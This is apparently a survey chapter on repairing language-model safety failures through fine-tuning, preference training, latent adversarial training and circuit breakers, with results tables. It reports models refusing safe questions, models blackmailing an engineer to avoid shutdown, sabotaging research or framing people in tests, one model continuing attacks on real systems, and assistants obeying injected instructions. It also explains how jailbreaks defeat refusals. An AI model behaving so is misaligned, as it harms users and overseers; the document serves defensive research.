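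According to Liang and colleagues, many of the failures that remained after ARES's repair were also ambiguous, and trying to eliminate them would probably cause more over-refusal. A claim that only 4.3% of attacks still work therefore depends on where the judge draws the line in these cases. Testing related requests together makes that line easier to see. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt on the same topic, so developers can check whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises or simply avoids the topic.

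## Fine-tuning on the failures that were found

A confirmed failure consists of an input and a bad output. To train on it, a developer also needs a better output, or at least a way to score new ones, and enough ordinary examples to keep the model from overgeneralizing.

### From a failure to a training example

Suppose an assistant is summarising a user's emails and obeys an instruction in one of them to forward the others to a stranger. It should have ignored the instruction and finished the summary. Refusing the whole task would also have kept the emails private, but a model trained to refuse here might stop summarising whenever someone sends the user a suspicious email.

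Writing thousands of good responses by hand is slow, so developers often have a model write them. In context distillation, the developer adds an instruction that makes the model behave well, records the answer, and deletes the instruction before training. The model then learns to behave well without the instruction. The instruction in *MART*, a Meta project by Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), was a short warning that people may ask for unsafe content. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI insert the safety policy for the topic and also record the model's reasoning, so the model learns to reason about the policy without having it in the prompt.

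Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the full procedure that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5:

1. The team generated varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email, and planted invented private data in them.
2. Automated attacks, including TAP, searched for injections that made the model leak the data. The team used the results to seed another method, which produced many thousands more.
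3. For each successful injection, the team generated a new response with an added warning against exposing private information. It kept the response only if the attack now failed and the model still did what the user had asked.

The team also kept the corrected responses close to the model's usual output, to reduce the risk of damaging its other abilities.

A model trained on attacks and safe responses can learn to react to surface features, such as an aggressive tone. Developers therefore add harmless requests with the same features, paired with helpful answers, as in the WildTeaming training set. They also mix in ordinary data. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, combined 2,000 safety examples with 7,000 general ones in the first round of training and with 14,000 in each later round. According to Ge and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 needed about ten times as much helpfulness data as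 safety data. Neither addition corrects faulty labels, which the model also learns.

### What each objective rewards

Let $p$ be the prompt, $r_0$ a safe answer and $r_1$ an unsafe one, and let $\pi_\theta(r \mid p)$ be the probability that the model answers $p$ with $r$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(r_0 \mid p)$$

The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The unsafe answer does not appear in the formula, so the loss does not directly penalize it.

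Preference training uses both answers. The usual method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_0\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_0\mid p)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_1\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_1\mid p)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before this round of training, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the probability of the safe answer and halving that of the unsafe one lowers the loss to $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. The loss depends only on how much the safe answer's probability changes relative to the unsafe one's, so cutting the unsafe answer's probability to a quarter and leaving the safe one alone would lower the loss just as much.

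Diao and colleagues compared the two objectives on the same data, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training that answered 62% of their test prompts unsafely. After one round, the rate was 21% with preference training and 68% with supervised training. After two rounds, it was 11% with preference training and 33% with supervised training. The comparison used only one small model, and MART's results show that supervised training can work much better.

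In reinforcement learning, the reward can also reflect how bad a lapse is. OpenAI multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a very helpful answer with a minor violation might score $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, slightly less than a fully safe but moderately helpful answer at $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Shi et al. and Yuan et al. both combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

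MART updates the attacker and the defender in turn. Both started from LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, and the attacker began with about 1,700 prompts written by people. In each round:

1. The attacker writes new prompts similar to those that worked before, and the defender answers them.
2. One reward model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
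4. The defender trains on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The share of answers that the safety model judged unsafe fell as follows:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same human writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
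| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The first row shows a drop of 85%, but the reward model that measured it had also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller drop on those prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. Helpfulness scores on the team's own test fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about a tenth of the attacks still worked, too few to produce enough training data.

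They also tried GCG as the attacker. Its suffixes drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after one repair. Training on them brought only a mediocre improvement on prompts in ordinary language.

MART's defender learns nothing from a prompt that draws only unsafe answers, even though its attacker learns from it. SEAS narrows this gap by sampling five answers to each attack and training the defender on a pair of one safe and one unsafe answer, but at least one of the five still has to be safe. Its attacker also learns from pairs, in which a prompt that worked is preferred over one that failed.

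After three rounds, the SEAS defender answered 7% of the team's test prompts unsafely, down from 62%. But Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. The table gives the attack success rate over repeated attempts:

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
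| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final defender looks almost fully repaired when tested against the original attacker. But the final attacker still succeeded against it 74% of the time, even though that attacker had been trained using attacks on the previous defender. The final defender was clearly still vulnerable, although some of those successes may be false alarms because the classifier that judged them, Llama Guard 2, also judged the attacks during training.

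Repeating the loop helped. After three separate rounds, the defender answered 7% of the test prompts unsafely, compared with 27% when the team trained the original defender once on the data from all three rounds. The improvement didn't come from the general data, because training on it alone made the model slightly less safe.

### Repairs in released models

Microsoft used a slower version of the loop, which involved people, for its Phi-3 family of small models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle. One team assembled safety data, trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and chose promising versions by their scores on safety and quality tests. A separate red team attacked those versions with direct requests and known jailbreaks, in single prompts and in longer conversations. The first team then made new training data to address the weaknesses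 the red team reported.

Several rounds of this cycle reduced harmful output by an average of 75% on a set of prompts that the red team had used. This is good evidence that the cycle repaired the failures the red team found, but weaker evidence about other failures, because those findings had guided the repair. The red team could still use a role-play built up over several turns to get harmful content from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in all four languages it tested.

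For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues kept some tools out of the training data. Email was in it and the calendar was not. They then ran new searches against the repaired model and compared the success rates with those for Gemini 2.0:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
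| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Fine-tuning worked best against Beam Search, which tries random tokens. It worked less well against TAP and Actor-Critic, which produce ordinary language, and hardly at all against TAP on the calendar. But when the team replayed 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new searches.

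The two Gemini models also differ in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. They found that the training did not noticeably reduce general ability. Adding the written warning, a few sentences in the prompt, cut TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case the warning reduced the attack's success more than the fine-tuning did.

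### Turning one attack into a thousand

A developer who notices a new jailbreak in use may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model summarise the strategy, then write 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful aims. They used these attacks to test five defences.

The best defence fine-tuned a separate classifier on the generated attacks and harmless queries from real users. The classifier screened each input before it reached the chatbot, which was left unchanged. After the team had seen one example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher, more than 15-fold. Generating more variants per example made the defence much more effective.

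A developer can retrain a classifier quickly, with little risk to the chatbot's other abilities, and can adjust its threshold to limit false alarms. Peng and colleagues did so and saw few extra refusals, though they note that the classifier had also been trained on harmless queries from the same collection they used to test it. But the chatbot itself is as vulnerable as before to anything that gets past the filter. The method also depends on someone noticing the first attack, and the altered versions all came from strategies the team had already seen.

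### The cost in harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as where to buy a can of coke. They cover ten types, including double meanings, video games and historical events. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also has 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process.

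With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models are too sensitive to particular words. For example, Llama 2 often recognised that a question was about a video game but refused anyway.

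Microsoft ran XSTest on Phi-3 and its competitors:

| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes a trade-off in which models that refuse more unsafe questions tend to refuse more safe ones. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Llama 3 refused more unsafe questions than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many safe ones. XSTest can miss over-refusal because its questions are single English sentences. Diao and colleagues had experts write 300 harmless prompts in the style of their attacks, and Llama 3 8B often refused them. The SEAS defender refused fewer of them as training went on.

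Ge and colleagues varied the amount of safety data by raising and lowering the scores an answer needed to be included. Neither safety nor helpfulness rose steadily with the number of examples, and fairly strict thresholds gave the best results. The experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality, because looser thresholds let in more examples but also worse ones.

OpenAI's reward for helpfulness and safety is one response to over-refusal, and is part of a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer that omits operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that similarly moves away from bare refusals.

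Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and credits safety advice and alternatives. Ratings from human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy are better evidence of greater helpfulness. They rated the two versions about equally safe, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

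The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed the same tendency.

### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Fine-tuning can change how an answer begins without changing much about how it continues. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, shows that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. A model writes an answer $y$ one token at a time, so the answer's probability is a product:

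$$\pi_\theta(y \mid p) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t})$$

Training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering only the probabilities of its first few tokens, as happens when the model learns to open with an apology. The later tokens remain nearly as likely as before, given the tokens that precede them. Once an attack gets the model past the opening, the model is therefore likely to complete the harmful answer. This is why GCG can succeed by getting the model to begin with a phrase of agreement.

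Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also wear away such a thin layer. As one remedy, Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities at the start of an answer. This makes the existing refusal harder to remove but doesn't extend it to the rest of the answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppresses the later tokens of an unsafe answer more strongly than standard DPO does. From the 20th to the 100th token, the measured suppression per token averaged 9.0 for staged training and 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged models were also more resistant when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer.

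### Training on cases and training on reasons

Some safety failures occur even though no one has asked the model to do anything harmful. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model acting as an office assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to repair these failures in Claude Sonnet 4, using three such tests that covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

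In the first approach, researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. In the second, they regenerated the responses with added instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. In the third, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Added training data | Amount | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
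|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even on dilemmas much like those in the training set. For the advice data, response quality mattered most. Claude had revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

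The separate audits matter more for a developer because they cover situations unlike the training data. The model trained on advice did best overall in these audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in the audits, which made the remaining problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

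Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. When the failure is a symptom of a broader problem, they recommend teaching the model reasons, preferably along with examples of good behaviour and a wide range of training situations. Even adding unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises sped up improvement on the dilemmas. Their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't know exactly why the explanations help.

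Anthropic has applied these techniques to all its production models since Opus 4.5. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking a company's systems after recognising that they were real. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

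## Adversarial training on a model's internal representations

MART and SEAS update their attacks only between rounds of training. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it attacks the current model at every step, which is hard to do with text because each attack takes so long to generate. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 chip. At that rate, a training run of 500 steps with eight new attacks per step would need about 1,333 chip-hours for the attacks alone. To avoid this, researchers have either reused old attacks and kept improving them, or skipped text and altered the model's internal representations directly.

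### R2D2's pool of attack strings

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues released with HarmBench, keeps a pool of 180 attack strings. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and adjusts the model's weights. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours.

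For an attack string $x$, let $t$ be the harmful opening that GCG aims for and $t_r$ a fixed refusal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big) - \log f_\theta(t_r\mid x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term trains the model not to produce the harmful opening, and the second trains it to produce the refusal. The third is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

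Mazeika and colleagues compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, on HarmBench's 400 text requests:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, a similar token search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

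The contrast is starker on the 200 standard requests, where GCG's success rate fell from 90.5% to zero while TAP's fell only from 83% to 76.5%. The repair mostly works against attacks similar to the one it targeted, though it also carried over to human-written templates, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

Some of that wider resistance may be over-refusal. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the R2D2 model refused a plain command to tell a story but told one when asked politely. It also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely. HarmBench's requests are phrased as commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

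### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Text can only select embeddings from a fixed table, but during training a developer can change them to any values. This allows the same kind of smooth search that works for images. Xhonneux and colleagues use this search in a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT).

Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, and let $\hat{y}$ be a harmful answer to it. The attacker solves

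$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \log f_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every token } i$$

The search follows the gradient for ten steps. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far each token's embedding can move, to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length in these experiments. The developer then trains the model to refuse anyway, with a loss much like R2D2's:

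$$\min_\theta\; -\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^\star) + \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^\star) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here $y$ is a refusal. A second version, CAPO, replaces the likelihoods with a preference loss similar to DPO's and needs no separate data on harmless conversations.

Each attack takes 20 forward and backward passes in total, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving over a whole training run, but they assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 steps on batches of 256. With the settings that Mazeika and colleagues report, R2D2 needs about 10 million passes, roughly 19 times CAPO's total.

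CAT made all the models tested more resistant to text attacks, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests. Fine-tuning Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, in the same way but without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations matter. Increasing $\varepsilon$ made Gemma more robust but less useful, to the point that it was no longer useful at all.

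Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under perturbation and its loss under GCG, and suggest that perturbation loss can serve as a proxy for GCG loss. For a correlation that strong, the reported significance level, $p = 0.0075$, corresponds to only four data points, all of them versions of Gemma. The correlation also gives no evidence about attacks in ordinary language.

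### Perturbing the hidden layers

As text passes through a model, each layer produces a new set of numbers for every token, called hidden states or activations. Later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, which is the reason for perturbing them instead. A small shift there might do the work of many different rewordings. In earlier work on this latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues had the attacker push the model away from the correct answer in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful answer to aim for. If $f_\theta$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ for those after it, the attacker solves

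$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat{y}\big)$$

and the developer trains the model to give the safe answer under that $\delta$. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own bound, and only at the positions of the user's prompt. Against some attacks the untargeted version did about as well, and against others much worse.

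Sheshadri and colleagues' full method also perturbs the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the perturbations cut it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates are uncertain because the researchers estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the attacks the judge counted as successful may have failed. They also found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

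On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer chip-hours. Counting passes overstates how much hardware time the method saves because it leaves out how efficiently the hardware runs them.

Perturbations may also reach failures that a text search is unlikely to find, such as a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by tampering with the training data, that appears when the input contains its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the hidden states towards a rough description of the bad behaviour, which helped DPO remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

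### Removing the direction for refusal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, dispensed with the inner search. Their method, ReFAT, relies on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. To find the direction at a given layer, they subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

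$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}} h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}} h(x)$$

With $\hat{r}$ as $r$ scaled to length 1, they can remove that direction from any hidden state:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

Yu and colleagues first checked whether text attacks have a similar effect. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates all moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, against the refusal direction. When the team reset this one direction to its usual value for harmful requests, almost all the previously successful attacks stopped working. This is the best evidence that a single internal change can stand in for several kinds of text attack, because it tests whether the shift causes the attacks to succeed, not just whether the attacks produce similar shifts.

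Their claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation has weaker support. They compared it with 99 random directions per request. In a space with thousands of dimensions, few random directions affect refusal much, so beating them doesn't rule out a worse perturbation that a proper search could find.

During training, ReFAT removes the direction from some of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse regardless. It recomputes the direction every four steps, since the hidden states shift as the model learns. The team compared several methods on Mistral 7B, giving attack success rates as the average of three judges:

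| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Safe XSTest questions answered | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% | – |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

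CAT resisted the PAIR attack no better than plain refusal training, and R2D2 did only slightly better. ReFAT halved PAIR's success rate with a fraction of the computation CAT and R2D2 required, and without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Its advantage was smaller on Llama 3 8B, where CAT and a model from Sheshadri and colleagues both resisted the GCG attack slightly better than ReFAT did. All the Mistral versions scored within two points of the original model on MMLU.

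Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT model. They tended to make it answer in another language or in slang, whereas Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from standard English instructions.

### Perturbing reworded requests

Perturbations explore the neighbourhood of a request, and a reworded request may lie well outside that neighbourhood. *MixAT* (2025) therefore applies perturbations to rewordings as well as to the originals. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is a set of rewordings of $x$, the attacker may use any input in

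$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

A language model writes the rewordings in advance, using 40 persuasion strategies. This costs less than a dollar per training run. Half the training batches use the rewordings, and the other half use the plain request.

The tests on Zephyr 7B used 40 HarmBench requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded, including simply asking:

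| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Safe XSTest questions answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Latent adversarial training | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Rewordings only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
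| MixAT with some GCG strings | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on rewordings alone protected well against PAIR but poorly against GCG, while CAT protected well against GCG but poorly against PAIR. Combining them protected against both attacks. Alternating between rewordings and perturbations, instead of applying one on top of the other, left 22.5% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack. Generating all the attacks against the original model instead of the current one roughly doubled the share of requests vulnerable to at least one attack.

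However, these models also refuse many safe requests. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 98% to 40%. With training on rewordings alone, the model still answered 84% of the safe questions, but at least one attack succeeded on 70% of requests.

Published results for the same defence can also differ widely. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 48% in HarmBench and 40% in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, but 7.5% in *MixAT*. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore rank CAT well above R2D2 against PAIR, while *MixAT* ranks CAT well below. With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone can't explain a gap this wide. One possible cause is the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Xhonneux and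 colleagues found that R2D2 refused far more with the template than without it. The *MixAT* team also could not reproduce the robustness of the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with latent adversarial training and released, even with the published code.

### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, later worked on a defence that needs no attacker in training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that attacks are endlessly varied but must all end in a harmful answer, so a defence can target the hidden states that produce such answers. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

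$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}-h_{\text{new}}\rVert_{2,\ \text{harmless}}$$

On harmful text, the first term is 1 when the new hidden states point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers this term by turning the new states away from the old ones until they no longer carry the information the model would need to continue. On harmless text, the second term keeps the new hidden states close to the old ones. The weight shifts from the first term to the second during training. For models that already refuse well, the harmful examples contain only the answers, without the requests, so the model learns to stop a harmful answer it has already started.

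On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate over ten tests, including plain requests, was 76.7% for the refusal-trained model, 31.7% for R2D2 and 9.8% with circuit breakers. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, with a success rate of 7.8%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. Against PAIR, the rate was 59.9% for R2D2 and 23.3% for circuit breakers. When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, it was 46.9% for R2D2 and 4.9% for circuit breakers. On MT-Bench, which tests conversational ability but not over-refusal, the model with circuit breakers scored 7.53, close to the original's 7.60, while R2D2 scored 6.00. Each training step for circuit breakers needs only a pass through both copies of the model and an ordinary update, with no search for a perturbation.

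Most of these attacks were standard, and an adaptive attack built around the defence is a harder test. The method also requires someone to supply examples that cover the range of harmful outputs, rather than the range of inputs that cause them. Such examples are difficult to supply for prompt injections, which may trigger actions that look ordinary.

### Adversarial training on larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *MixAT* also tested Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which cost $30 and $53 to train. At least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests to the 14-billion model and 7.5% of requests to the 32-billion model. Both models answered fewer than half of XSTest's safe questions, so over-refusal persisted at these larger sizes.

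Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the effect of model size more systematically, using models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models against GCG's text attacks instead of perturbations, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam, where success is easy to define. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. HarmBench likewise found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

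Adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more computation to process.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time, as the developer spends more on training. If $A$ is the attacker's computation and $D$ the developer's, the relation is roughly

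$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

and $s$ was below 1 for every model size. With an invented value of $s = 0.5$, a developer who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. But the whole curve moved in the developer's favour as models grew, so defence might eventually become cheaper than attack if the trend continues. Howe and colleagues add that cheaper training in latent space could also change the balance, which they did not test.

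Size helped less when attacks differed from those used in training. After training on attacks at the end of the prompt, large models also resisted attacks placed nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the same attack at the beginning of the prompt.

### Whether one perturbation can stand in for many attacks

Suppose that every attack $a$ in some family $\mathcal{A}$ moves the hidden state of a request by no more than $\varepsilon$. Then, with the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measuring how unsafe the response is,

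$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}\big(h(a(x))\big) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h(x)+\delta\big)$$

Lowering the right-hand side would protect against every attack in the family, including those nobody has invented yet. Training on perturbations is attractive for this reason, but the protection depends on the assumption about $\varepsilon$.

For embeddings, the supposition is false even for GCG, which adds a suffix of new tokens instead of shifting existing ones. Yet CAT protects against GCG. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on linear transformers, a simplified kind of model. It derives an upper limit on the harm that attacks on the original input can do after training on embedding perturbations. The limit falls as the permitted perturbation grows,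 which fits the experiments with $\varepsilon$, but working language models are far more complex than linear transformers.

Adversarial training has more difficulty with reworded requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models may refuse a request written as an elaborately optimised string but answer it in the past tense or in another language. They trace this to two errors. Training may start from too narrow a set of prompts, or it may miss the worst perturbation of a given prompt, and better perturbations correct only the second error.

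Hu and colleagues work backwards from harmful answers. For each one, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write 1,000 prompts that could plausibly have led to it. They keep the 16 most effective and apply CAT to those. They report considerably greater robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the average worst-case loss on the generated prompts differs from that on natural ones by at most $2M\eta$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\eta$ measures how far the generated prompts depart from natural ones. The theorem assumes without proof that $\eta$ is small. The answers still come from HarmBench, so the training doesn't cover failures missing from that list.

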